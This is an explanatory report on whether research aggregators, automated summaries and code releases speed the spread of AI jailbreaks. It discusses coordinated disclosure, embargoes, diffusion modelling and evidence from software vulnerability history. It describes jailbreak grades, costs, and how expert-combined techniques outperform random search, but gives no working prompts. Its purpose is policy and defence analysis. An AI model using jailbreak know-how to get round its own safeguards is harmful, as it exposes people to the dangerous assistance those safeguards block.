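# How automated research summaries and code releases affect the spread of AI jailbreak techniques

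## From a research paper to someone who uses it

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards, which are the training, automatic filters and monitoring with which a developer tries to keep the model from helping with, for example, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack. Researchers look for jailbreaks to find out where safeguards fail, and many publish their results as preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. Research aggregators then collect, rank, summarise or read aloud new papers, largely by machine, and share the output through feeds, podcasts and social media accounts. Some researchers also publish a code release, which is software that carries out the paper's method.

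This practice raises the empirical question of whether aggregation speeds the spread of jailbreaks to low-skill users, people who could follow a ready-made technique but could not devise one or implement one from a paper. It also raises the policy question of whether rules about who learns of a jailbreak first, and how much detail goes public, reduce harm more than they hinder research. Governments have already begun to act on reports of jailbreaks. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), the US Commerce Department responded to such reports in June 2026 by imposing export controls on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic then cut off public access to it.

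### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sorts jailbreaks into three grades by how much they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets past the filters, but only for requests that are probably harmless and that the developer blocks as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks a wide range of dangerous behaviours. The grade matters for how a technique spreads, because a universal jailbreak is useful to anyone with a harmful aim, while a narrow one is worth passing on only to people who want the specific behaviour it unblocks.

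Tests differ in what they count as a "universal" jailbreak. In an earlier trial of its filters, Anthropic gave outside testers ten forbidden questions and counted a jailbreak as universal only if the model answered all ten in detail. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety non-profit FAR.AI, requires a success rate above 75% in at least one of five dangerous fields. Timm and colleagues assembled 1,000 random combinations of mostly public techniques and found 63 universal jailbreaks for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding none on this test is weak evidence of safety, as they acknowledge. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

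### How a jailbreak differs from a flaw in ordinary software

A typical software vulnerability comes from an error in code, which an engineer can usually find and correct before checking that the attack no longer works. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) explains why this process suits machine learning badly. A model's behaviour is probabilistic, so a prompt may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, and no clear line separates a model that an attacker has broken from one that has made an ordinary mistake. Repair may mean retraining the model or changing its design. Outsiders also struggle to confirm a flaw, because companies update hosted models without showing users a version number, and nobody can reproduce the problem once it is fixed.

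Claims about jailbreaks are therefore expressed as rates. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, ask researchers to state how often the relevant prompts produce the bad output. Repairs are also described by rates. Anthropic described its response to the June 2026 report as a new filter that blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless programming requests. This complicates fix time, the period between a developer learning of a flaw and the technique no longer working on its deployed model. Somebody has to decide what failure rate counts as "no longer working" and whether a reworded version counts as the same technique.

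Google has said that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, arguing that some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Hosted models have one advantage over traditional software. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), the handbook of a long-standing coordinator of software flaws, notes in its current web edition that providers of online services can often protect most customers quickly, whereas a patch for installed software does nothing until the customer installs it. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, lack that advantage because the developer can improve the next version but cannot repair the copies people already have.

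The other large difference is that jailbreaks can transfer between models. A coding error usually affects one product, or the products that share a component, but a jailbreak found on one company's model may work on a rival's even though the two share no code. Longpre and Appel treat such transferable flaws as a central reason for reporting to more than one developer. If only the first company fixes the flaw, the second company's users remain exposed, and a public announcement of the fix may alert attackers that they could use the jailbreak on the second company's model.

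### The chain from discovery to use

Discovering a jailbreak takes either expertise or a budget for trial and error. Timm and colleagues put the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but those figures are for someone who already has their toolkit, which combines 67 separate techniques. Once someone has found a jailbreak, the next person no longer has to work out which of many plausible ideas succeeds.

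The finder may then report the jailbreak to the developer. A private report lets the developer try to repair the model without helping potential attackers. Many researchers appear to skip this step. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) audited 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that present AI agents able to carry out hacking tasks on their own. Nine of the papers, or 17%, bypassed a model's safeguards, and none of the nine mentioned telling the model's provider. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology and found none that declared giving a vendor advance notice. Many of those 80 papers attacked old or self-trained models, for which notice would have been less useful, and some researchers in both audits may have sent a report without mentioning it in their paper. The work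 of reporting is also part of the explanation. According to *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), companies that receive a report do not share it with others by default, so a person who finds a jailbreak affecting several models has to notify each company separately. People post many jailbreaks on social media instead, without writing a paper.

The next step is the preprint. Lent and colleagues count posting a paper on an open archive as public disclosure, and readers of the paper don't have to rediscover the method. A typical attack paper names the technique, explains why its authors think it works and reports how often it succeeded on which models. The reader still needs technical vocabulary, patience and enough skill to fill in whatever the authors left out. A paper can also appear before a fix without supplying a working attack. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) went online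 before its authors had finished notifying the affected companies, so it gives only aggregate success rates and withholds the dataset, the generating software and all product-specific details.

A machine-generated summary turns twenty pages of specialist prose into a few plain sentences, so someone without the vocabulary can learn what kind of technique the paper describes and how well it worked without reading it. A subscriber to a feed or podcast who never searches for new papers on jailbreaks will still come across one if a ranking algorithm or an account with many followers picks it out.

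Public code spares users the work of implementing a technique, which is the hard part for most low-skill users. Of the 54 papers that Happe and Cito examined, 21 (39%) came with public code and another six (11%) printed offensive prompts without the full software. Four withheld or restricted the code for security reasons, and the remaining 23 did not mention availability. These papers concern hacking agents, and only some use jailbreaks as a means to an end, so the figures describe practice in a related field. Without public code, defenders must also rebuild an attack before they can test their own systems against it. Lent and colleagues therefore regard it as a failing that 36% of the 80 papers they examined had no usable public code.

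Anyone using a research repository still has to install software, get access to a model and deal with errors. Somebody may turn the code into a website or simple program that removes those chores too, so that the end user supplies little more than a goal. Even then, the user may lack the means to do harm, because a model's answer can be wrong or incomplete in ways that only an expert would notice. For this reason, Anthropic gives a jailbreak a lower danger score when its user needs expert judgement to tell good outputs from bad.

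For a hosted model, the chain ends with a fix, if one comes. Real cases do not follow this order. Researchers often release code on the same day as the preprint, a careful finder may wait for the fix before publishing anything, and someone who discovers a working prompt can share it directly with end users on social media. The harm depends on whether people who want to misuse the technique get it before it is fixed. Faster spread of a technique that no longer works on any deployed model does little harm, except where open-weight copies remain vulnerable.

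### Awareness, understanding and ability

Aggregation could change a potential user's awareness, understanding, and ability. Awareness is knowing that a technique exists, understanding is knowing what it does and why it works, and ability is being able to make it work on a live model. Someone can be aware of a technique without understanding it, and good enough software can let them use it without understanding it.

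Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks makes a similar division, with separate scores for "discoverability", how easily a person can get the recipe for a jailbreak, and "ease of weaponization", the effort needed to turn the recipe into a working attack. A summary mostly affects discoverability, because a few sentences have room for a method's name, general idea and headline success rate, but usually leave out the exact wording, settings and sequence on which success depends. Code preserves those details, and a person can run it without knowing what they are for.

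Timm and colleagues' results suggest that there can be a wide gap between knowing jailbreak techniques and using them well. When experts chose which techniques to combine, 385 out of 500 combinations were universal against Grok 4.5, compared with 63 out of 1,000 in a random search of the same techniques. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 231 out of 500 and 18 out of 1,000. Timm and colleagues also adapted most published methods before testing them. They expected word-for-word copies of public prompts to do worse, because providers patch exact attacks that circulate widely, while the underlying mechanism still works in new wording. This favours experts, who can rebuild an attack from its mechanism, over low-skill users who copy a famous prompt, the version most likely to have stopped working.

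The distinction between summaries and code has two weaknesses. First, jailbreaks consist largely of ordinary language, so if a technique is simple enough to state in one sentence, an accurate summary is all a reader needs to use it. Software security has no close parallel, because a description of a flaw is plainly different from a program that exploits it. Second, if a user can give a paper to a coding agent and get working software back, withholding the code protects much less than it used to, and knowing about the paper may be most of what the user needs. In the remaining cases, a summary probably helps low-skill users mainly by leading them to a repository or tool they would not otherwise have found.

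### How software security came to coordinate disclosure

People in software security have argued for decades about what someone who finds a flaw should do with it, and their terms have carried over to AI. Full disclosure means immediately publishing the details of a flaw, whether or not a fix exists. Coordinated disclosure means telling the affected developers first and publishing after a fix or an agreed period. During that period, called the embargo, everyone involved keeps the flaw from the public. Safe harbour is a developer's promise not to sue or ban researchers who test its systems in good faith. A clearinghouse is an independent body that receives reports of flaws and passes them to every affected party.

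The institution behind much of this practice dates from November 1988, when the Morris worm, a self-spreading program, hit about 6,000 computers. Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015) reports that officials at DARPA, the US defence research agency, expected more such attacks and turned to the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. This led to the Computer Emergency Response Team, whose coordination centre, CERT/CC, has handled reports of software flaws ever since.

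CERT/CC's policy of October 2000 was an early form of this compromise. CERT/CC (2000) promised to publish every flaw reported to it after 45 days, whether or not a patch existed, with exceptions for unusual cases. The deadline addressed a complaint from researchers, who often felt that only publication would force a vendor to act. However, CERT/CC refused to distribute exploits, programs that make use of a flaw, because in its experience they helped few people compared with the number attackers used them to harm. This division between information and code is close to the one between understanding an attack and being able to carry it out. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* still describes coordinated disclosure in similar terms. The finder and vendor negotiate a date, publish together and typically withhold the proof of concept, a working example of the attack.

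Jailbreaks strain this arrangement because it depends on a vendor who can fix the problem. CERT/CC had no obvious party to notify when it warned that specially crafted inputs could fool any machine-learning system trained by gradient descent, the standard method. The inventors of the method had deployed none of the affected products, and nobody had a list of the companies that had. The main developers affected by a universal jailbreak are easy to identify, but CERT/CC warns that each added party and each extension of the embargo makes a leak more likely. According to *FMF Information-Sharing*, the member companies of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information on vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearinghouse that would also take reports from users and outside researchers,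 notify all affected developers at the same time and keep the embargo short.

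## What theory predicts about publishing attacks

An embargo keeps information from defenders as well as attackers, so the case for one depends on which side gains more from publication. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out the factors that decide this. They were responding to a dispute that began in February 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a text-generating model, for fear of misuse. Critics used arguments from software security, saying that attackers would build their own version anyway and that defenders needed the real model to prepare. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published their copy to show that holding it back was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe thought such arguments were often right about software but saw no reason to assume they applied to AI.

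The theory in this section covers only whether publishing research with harmful uses increases or reduces those harms. It leaves out other benefits of openness, such as scientific progress and outside scrutiny of AI companies, so a finding that publication harms security would not settle whether to publish.

### Who gains from a published jailbreak

Publishing an attack doesn't help an attacker who would have acquired the knowledge anyway, a factor Shevlane and Dafoe call "counterfactual possession". For jailbreaks, whether an attacker would have done so depends heavily on the target model. In Timm and colleagues' tests, random search broke Grok 4.5 so easily that a published jailbreak would save an attacker with a good toolkit very little effort. A published jailbreak for a model on which the same search found nothing would give most attackers something they probably would not have found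 alone. Publication therefore helps attackers most against the best-defended models.

Researchers also argue that if they don't publish, someone else soon will. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude this argument because everyone in a field could make it at once. They suggest researchers ask what they would want the whole field to do. The same test applies to research aggregators. One podcast that skips a jailbreak paper has little effect if a dozen others cover it, but aggregators might have a considerable effect if they all skipped it.

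The attacker must also notice the research, understand it and have whatever else the attack requires. Shevlane and Dafoe say that noticing and understanding depend partly on the channel through which the knowledge spreads and on how it is presented, and an aggregator changes both. They also ask how close a publication comes to containing everything needed for an attack. A paper that includes its exact prompts may contain nearly everything needed to get a forbidden answer, but using that answer to build a weapon would take more than the paper provides.

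Publishing an attack most helps people who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone", and it shifts with what the researchers release. A scientific insight mostly helps people near the top of the range, while code mostly helps people lower down, since experts could rebuild it from the paper. AI tools probably move both ends of the zone downwards. A coding agent that can implement a paper lets people who used to need the code work from the paper alone, and cheap automated search lets some people near the top find attacks without the paper.

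To judge how much publication helps defenders, Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether defenders already knew of the problem, how many more people would work on it after publication, whether a good solution exists and how hard it is to distribute. Programmers can often write a patch for a software flaw within weeks, and the patch removes the flaw completely and installs automatically. Door locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system. Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI misuse to resemble the locks more than the software, because it often exploits social habits. Criminals had already used synthetic speech to impersonate a chief executive by telephone, and nobody can patch people's tendency to trust a familiar voice. They tentatively concluded that publication would harm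 security on balance in "a significant fraction of cases".

Jailbreaks fit that argument only partly. Developers can easily distribute a fix for a hosted model, but a complete fix is hard to find, as Anthropic's response to the June 2026 report showed. Defenders may also gain less from a paper if the developer's own testers have already found the technique, although that report evidently led Anthropic to build something new.

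However, a developer can learn all this from a private report. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, compares military secrecy with the open-source tradition and concludes that disclosure helps defenders more when a system has many third-party users, when nobody can inform defenders without also informing attackers, and when no authority can make everyone adopt the defence. None of these conditions holds for a jailbreak of a hosted model. A few developers need to know, a researcher can contact them privately, and each can impose a fix on its own service. Open-weight models are closer to Swire's open-source case, because many organisations may be running copies and publication may be the only way to warn them all.

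### How fast a technique spreads

Shevlane and Dafoe's factors concern who gains from a publication more than how quickly. Speed matters for jailbreaks because a fix can end a technique's usefulness. In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass published an equation for sales of new consumer goods, in which some people buy because of outside influences such as advertising and others because earlier buyers have influenced them. For a jailbreak, let F be the share of possible users who have the technique at time t:

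dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

The left side is the rate at which F grows. On the right, 1 − F is the share of possible users who do not yet have the technique. They pick it up from outside sources, such as feeds and podcasts, at rate p, and from other users, for example in forums, at rate qF. The second rate rises as more people have the technique to pass on.

To solve the equation, divide both sides by (p + qF)(1 − F) and integrate. If nobody has the technique at the start, the result is

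ln[(p + qF)/(1 − F)] = (p + q)t + ln p

and solving for F gives

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t))

In this example, q is 0.1 a day, and p is 0.002 a day for a slow feed and 0.01 a day for a fast one. These numbers are illustrative and are not estimates from any real jailbreak. The table gives the share of possible users who have the technique by the time a fix arrives.

| | Fix after 7 days | Fix after 14 days | Fix after 30 days |
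|---|---|---|---|
| Slow feed (p = 0.002) | 2% | 6% | 28% |
| Fast feed (p = 0.01) | 10% | 25% | 70% |

The fast feed is worse in every column, but a fast feed with a one-week fix exposes fewer people (10%) than a slow feed with a one-month fix (28%). The difference is larger for how long people have a working technique, which averages about 0.3 days over all possible users in the first case and 2.8 days in the second.

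With the fast feed, which raises p fivefold, F reaches 28% on day 15 instead of day 30, so the developer has to halve its fix time to keep F at the same level when the fix arrives. While few people have the technique, multiplying p by k moves the curve earlier by roughly ln(k)/q days, which is 16 days here. A larger q shrinks this shift, so feeds save attackers less time when a technique already spreads quickly through forums.

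Several features of real jailbreaks could change these results. The example's word-of-mouth rate is about a hundred times the average for consumer goods, about 0.38 a year. The equation also keeps p constant, whereas a podcast episode or viral post produces a burst of attention that fades. Concentrating the same attention in the first few days would make the fast feed look worse in the one-week column. If a code release quadrupled the number of people able to use a jailbreak, 10% of the larger group would be more people than 28% of the original one, and the comparison between the two feeds would reverse.

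Developers also read feeds, so p and fix time may not be independent. If wide coverage cut the fix time from 30 days to 10, fewer people would end up with a working technique than if the paper had gone unnoticed. A private report that led to the same quick fix would reduce that number further.

*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) modelled a similar race for ordinary software, in which attackers write exploits while defenders write and install patches. Installation was the slow part, with about half of vulnerabilities patched on half of the affected systems within roughly 100 days. In the model, automatic exploit-writing helped attackers more than automatic patch-writing helped defenders, but faster installation could matter more than either. Fixes to hosted AI models largely skip the installation stage, so a one-week fix for a jailbreak is at least conceivable.

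### What an embargo changes

Suppose the developer needs T days to fix a jailbreak and the researcher publishes after an embargo of E days. If nobody else learns of the technique in the meantime, it is public for T − E days before the fix, and exposure falls from F(T) to F(T − E). With the fast feed and a 30-day fix, a two-week embargo cuts exposure from 70% to about 30%, close to the slow feed's level with no embargo. An embargo of 30 days or more cuts exposure to zero.

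This calculation fails for open-weight models, because T never arrives for copies that people have already downloaded. As long as p is above zero, F keeps rising towards 1. A slower feed or a longer embargo delays people's access to a working technique but doesn't prevent it. Users of ordinary software have a reason to install patches because they are the potential victims, but the person running a downloaded model may be the would-be attacker, who has every reason to keep the old version.

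Delaying publication can still help if someone uses the time, for instance, to improve the next version of the model or strengthen defences against whatever the jailbreak enables. It is harder to decide when to publish a jailbreak that works on both hosted and open-weight models. Publishing once the hosted models are fixed still exposes every open-weight copy, but waiting for those copies to be fixed would mean never publishing.

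### Independent rediscovery

An embargo is also less effective if other people find the same technique on their own. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, measured how often this happened in software. They collected more than 2,600 reported vulnerabilities, mostly of high or critical severity, and found that at least two different parties had reported 12.7% of them. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android. For both products, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. These rates probably understate rediscovery, since people have little reason to report a flaw once it is public and attackers who find one don't report it.

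Other estimates are lower. Herr and colleagues cite a study of Microsoft bulletins that found a rate just under 8%. They also cite a RAND study of privately held vulnerabilities, in which other people discovered and made public only 5.76% within a year and under 1% within 90 days. At any of these rates, an embargo of a few weeks would usually hold.

AI tools may have made these estimates obsolete. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a review of AI in vulnerability research, that coordinated disclosure assumes discovery is scarce. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, an April 2026 thread on a security mailing list, the Linux kernel maintainer Greg KH (2026) wrote that different groups were reporting the same kernel bugs within the few days it took to merge a fix. Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, added that perhaps a third of Samba's valid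 security bugs were reported more than once. The Linux kernel's *Security bugs* guidance now requires reporters to treat any bug they found with AI help as public. Bachmeyer (2026), another participant in the thread, would refuse embargoes for such bugs because nobody knows who else has run the same tool and kept quiet about the results.

Those reports are maintainers' impressions from two projects, but they agree with one another, and the Bass equation gives a rough idea of how frequent rediscovery would affect a long embargo. Suppose, again for illustration, that outsiders find an embargoed jailbreak at a rate of 0.0002 a day, a tenth of the slow feed's p, and share it at the same rate as before. About 4% of possible users would have it after 30 days, 45% after 60 days, and 94% after 90 days, a common embargo in software. If the finders kept the technique to themselves, under 2% would have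 it even after 90 days. The danger therefore comes from rediscovery and sharing together, which is a reason to prefer short embargoes where finders are likely to share the technique.

Rediscovery rates are also less informative about jailbreaks than about software bugs. A software team wants to know whether someone else will find the same bug, but an attacker who wants help from an AI model can use any jailbreak that works. Keeping one technique secret protects a model very little if others are easy to find, even if nobody rediscovers the secret one.

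Bagnall argued, however, that AI also makes it easier to work out an exploit from a patch or announcement, so it becomes more important for everyone to release fixes at the same time, at least if the worry is opportunistic attacks by people with little skill. For jailbreaks, this strengthens the case for notifying all affected developers together, even if the embargo lasts only days.

### Whether secrecy is worth relying on

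The classic argument against secrecy comes from the 19th-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who held that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A key is a small secret that its owner can replace after a leak, and a language model's safeguards have no equivalent. If attackers learn that a certain kind of request gets past the safeguards, the developer must change the filters or retrain the model. By Kerckhoffs's standard, a safeguard that fails once attackers read a paper on how to bypass it was already inadequate.

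Swire explains why this standard suits computers better than, say, military bases. Secrecy works best against a first attack, and much less well when attackers can probe a defence with little effort, learn from each failure and try again. Anyone with access to a chatbot can do that, although a developer that monitors accounts can make it harder.

Anderson argues in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent* that, under ideal conditions, openness helps attackers and defenders equally. He considers software with many independent bugs, which testers find at random and fix immediately. After testing for a time t, the probability of a security failure is about K/t, where K depends on the initial quality of the code. Suppose secrecy makes every bug λ times harder to find. Attackers' chances fall by a factor of λ, but the defenders' testing has also been λ times less effective and has left more bugs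 for attackers to find. The two effects cancel, so the probability of a security failure is still about K/t.

Anderson wanted to draw attention to the conditions that fail in practice, and at least two of them fail for jailbreaks. Developers do not fix jailbreaks immediately, and during the delay only attackers benefit from knowing about them. Jailbreaks are also not independent, since one mechanism can work in many wordings and on several companies' models. Anderson's example of related flaws is the cryptographic processors that banks used to protect cash-machine PINs. For about 20 years, few people outside the payment industry took an interest in them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

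Both sides can use that history. Obscurity seems to have spared the banks public attacks for a long time, but it also let them keep relying on a fragile design. Supporters of embargoes can reply that Kerckhoffs's principle is about how to design a system, while an embargo is about how to handle a flaw in a system people already use. A developer can build safeguards on the assumption that attackers will study them and still ask a researcher to wait two weeks before publishing a particular jailbreak, because the secrecy only has to last until the flaw is fixed.

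An embargo can also remove the pressure on the developer to produce a fix. In the notation above, if an embargo of E days leads the developer to take E days longer over the fix, T − E is unchanged, so the public has a working technique for just as long. A fixed publication deadline like CERT/CC's guards against this.

### What would have to be measured

To estimate the effect of aggregation, researchers have to measure how much it raises p. Comparing papers that feeds picked up with papers they ignored would overstate the effect, because ranking algorithms favour papers that are already attracting attention. Download counts alone can't separate p from q, since a feed and a busy forum can produce similar early growth. Researchers would also need to know where visitors came from, and even then they would miss what people share in private chats.

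Measuring how many people could use a technique requires an experiment that gives low-skill users a summary, a paper or working code and records how many get the technique to work on a live model. To measure rediscovery, a clearinghouse could count duplicate reports, and repeated automated searches could show how much it costs to find any working jailbreak. Measuring fix time requires the dates of the report and the repair, the failure rate the developer accepted, and how well the repair holds up against reworded versions of the attack. Those records should also distinguish private reports from public ones, because much of the security case for publicity in this framework is that it gets jailbreaks fixed sooner.

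## What the record of software vulnerabilities shows

Software security has more than two decades of records on flaws and attacks. Public databases list known flaws with their dates and severity, security companies log attacks on their customers, and archives store published exploits. Researchers have combined these sources to estimate how publication affects vendors and attackers. They could not choose at random which flaws were published, so published flaws may differ from private ones in ways that also make vendors respond faster or attract attackers.

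### Whether publicity speeds up patches

In *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2004) studied how disclosure changed attackers' tendency to exploit flaws and vendors' tendency to release patches. Four of them later estimated, in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), that public disclosure multiplied a vendor's chance of releasing a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half. For example, if a vendor has a 2% chance each day of releasing a patch, the median wait is about 34 days. Raising the daily chance to 5% cuts the wait to about 14 days.

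Estimates of this kind come from hazard models. A simple one has the form

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βD + γS)

where h(t) is the chance per day that a vendor who has not yet released a patch by day t does so then, and h₀(t) is the baseline chance. D is 1 once the flaw is public and 0 before, and S is its severity. The factor e^β then gives the effect of disclosure among flaws of equal severity. The adjustment matters because vendors also respond faster to severe flaws, as the 2010 paper found.

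The answer can look quite different without the adjustment. Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software data, plotted a survival curve from figures that Arora's group had released for flaws from 2001 to 2003. A survival curve shows the share of flaws still unpatched over time. The curve did not support the popular belief that publicity speeds up patches, but a raw curve does not account for severity. If finders tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and vendors prioritize those, patches for privately reported flaws will look faster even if publicity would speed up the repair of any given flaw.

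The adjusted estimate is the better one to use, and it supports the researchers' complaint that vendors act only under pressure. It supports publishing immediately less strongly, because a fixed deadline like CERT/CC's creates much the same pressure.

### How publication changes the timing of attacks

The most detailed evidence on attackers comes from *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015). Mitra and Ransbotham compared flaws that went through full disclosure with flaws whose finders first told only the vendor or a security company. They report in a summary for LSE Business Review that they used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. These systems watch a network for signs of known attacks. In a review for a Temple University course, Bhattacharya adds that the alerts date from 2006 and 2007 and that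 the researchers took each flaw's characteristics from the US National Vulnerability Database.

The researchers used three kinds of statistical model. Non-linear regression can fit the curve along which attacks spread through a population of firms. A Cox model estimates the risk that a firm suffers its first attack on a given day, without assuming how the baseline risk changes over time. A Poisson model suits counts, such as the number of attacks. The database recorded characteristics of each flaw, so the researchers could separate the effect of disclosure from that of, for instance, a high severity score. They could not adjust for anything the database left out, such as how much a flaw interested attackers before anyone published it.

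Full disclosure made attacks begin sooner after a flaw was reported, spread faster and reach more firms. But the attacks also ended earlier, and their total number was about the same. Mitra and Ransbotham infer that publication made defenders act faster too, since attackers move on to other flaws once a technique stops working. They therefore do not conclude that limited disclosure is better.

Even if the total number of attempted attacks stays the same, moving them earlier and spreading them over more firms could produce more break-ins. Intrusion alerts count attempts, and an early attempt is more likely to reach an unpatched system. *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2013), an earlier analysis of 960 clients of a security provider, found that immediate disclosure slightly reduced the volume of attacks and only slightly increased the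 share of systems attacked. Both analyses found that attacks come sooner, with little change in their volume.

Full disclosure had a larger effect when finders reported many flaws at once. Mitra and Ransbotham suggest that attackers may deliberately concentrate on times when defenders are overloaded. If that pattern still holds, it matters now because AI tools have greatly increased the number of valid reports maintainers must handle. A developer dealing with several jailbreaks at once might be similarly exposed, although nobody has tested this.

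Paying people who find software flaws appears to reduce exploitation. In *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?*, Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey examined two years of alerts for flaws sold through markets, whose operators pay finders for reports and pass them on privately. They found that market-based disclosure slowed the spread of exploitation, lowered its risk and reduced the number of attempts, despite the concern that information would leak from the operators. Operators choose which flaws to pay for, so some of the difference may reflect the kinds of flaws that reach a market.

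### What working code adds

These studies compare ways of releasing information, with or without an exploit, but most flaws never get a public exploit. In *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines*, Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2020) followed 75,807 entries in CVE, the standard public catalogue of software flaws, and found public exploit code for about 4.1% of them within a year. For flaws that did have code, the median time to its publication was two days and the mean was 91. Exploit code thus tends to appear almost immediately, while a minority of flaws get it much later and raise the mean. Academic attack papers seem to come with code far more often. Happe and Cito found it for 39% of papers on hacking agents, though papers are a more select group than catalogue entries.

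The result depends on which date the delay is measured from. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that exploits appeared on average 37 days after the patch but 23 days before the flaw's official CVE entry. Defenders who waited for the CVE entry would often have acted after an exploit had already appeared.

Householder and colleagues also found that people were much more likely to publish exploit code for some types of programming error than for others. A higher severity score increased the likelihood only slightly, and the number of vendors affected made no apparent difference. If severity scores barely predict who writes an exploit, adjusting for them in studies of code and attacks would probably not remove much of a large effect, even though severity could influence both. The type of flaw is a more serious confounder.

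*Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7*, by the Cyentia Institute and Kenna Security, reports the largest effects. Kenna, which sold software for deciding what to patch first, commissioned the work and supplied data from nearly 500 organisations. The security company Fortinet supplied further records of attacks. Of the 59,695 flaws added to the CVE catalogue between 2017 and 2020, 6.5% had public exploit code, 3.7% had recorded attacks and 1.3% had both. Attackers therefore exploited about 20% of the flaws with public code and 2.6% of the others. But roughly two-thirds of the exploited flaws had no known public code.

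Among exploited flaws, those with public code saw nearly 15 times as much attack activity, across six times as many organisations. Some flaws are so easy to exploit that code hardly matters, so the researchers also compared only flaws that let an attacker run commands on a remote machine. Among these, the flaws with public code saw nearly 30 times as much activity.

They then compared code released before a patch with code released afterwards. Attacks came on average 98 days sooner with early code. The previous edition, Cyentia Institute and Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 6* (2020), reported that attackers were ahead of defenders for 12 of 15 months when code preceded the patch, and for about 9 of 15 overall. It estimated that attacks came 47 days sooner. The estimate roughly doubled mainly because the gap between the two curves keeps widening, so a longer study period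 produces a larger number. The finding that attacks come sooner with early code is therefore more reliable than the estimate of how much sooner.

Defenders did not appear to gain from early code. Organisations took an average of 63 days to apply fixes when code came first and 53 days when the patch came first. When code came first, security companies were also slower to produce detection signatures, the patterns their products use to recognise an attack. Cyentia Institute and Kenna Security suspect that a coordinated process gives these companies time to prepare. They conclude that early code does not prompt quicker patches, but their data cover how quickly customers install patches. Arora's group measured how quickly vendors write them, so both findings can hold.

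Cyentia Institute and Kenna Security also claim to have ruled out every other explanation for the earlier attacks. They tested whether early code led to earlier fixes or earlier detection, but the attacks may instead have caused the early release of code. When attackers find a flaw first, researchers may notice the attacks and publish code before the vendor has a patch. This would also inflate the difference between flaws with and without code, since researchers have more reason to write exploits for flaws that attackers already use. Publishing code plausibly does increase attacks, because attackers can add a public exploit directly to the tools they use to scan the internet, but 15-fold is better read as an upper estimate.

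These averages also don't capture everything defenders do with exploit code. Defenders use it to check whether their own systems are vulnerable, and knowing that an exploit exists helps them decide which of thousands of flaws to patch first. Someone could help them prioritize in the same way by announcing that a working exploit exists without publishing it.

### Exploitation in 2025 and 2026

Since then, the time between disclosure and attack seems to have fallen sharply. Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks it, publishes the following yearly figures for flaws that attackers exploited. The last column is the product of the second and fourth.

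| Year | Exploited flaws | Median days to exploitation | Exploited by the day of disclosure | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 273 | 771 | 19% | 52 |
| 2019 | 295 | 485 | 22% | 65 |
| 2020 | 359 | 231 | 23% | 83 |
| 2021 | 486 | 68 | 31% | 151 |
| 2022 | 450 | 68 | 34% | 153 |
| 2023 | 505 | 5.3 | 42% | 212 |

The median for 2024 is half a day. These medians exaggerate the change, because attackers have had eight years to make a first attack on a flaw from 2018 but only about two for one from 2024. Slow cases are therefore missing from the recent years, and the median would fall even if attackers had not changed.

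The number of flaws exploited by the day of disclosure does not have this problem, because every flaw in the record has already been disclosed. That number roughly quadrupled between 2018 and 2023. Better detection probably explains some of the rise. AI can explain little of it, because few attackers in those years had a model that could write exploits reliably.

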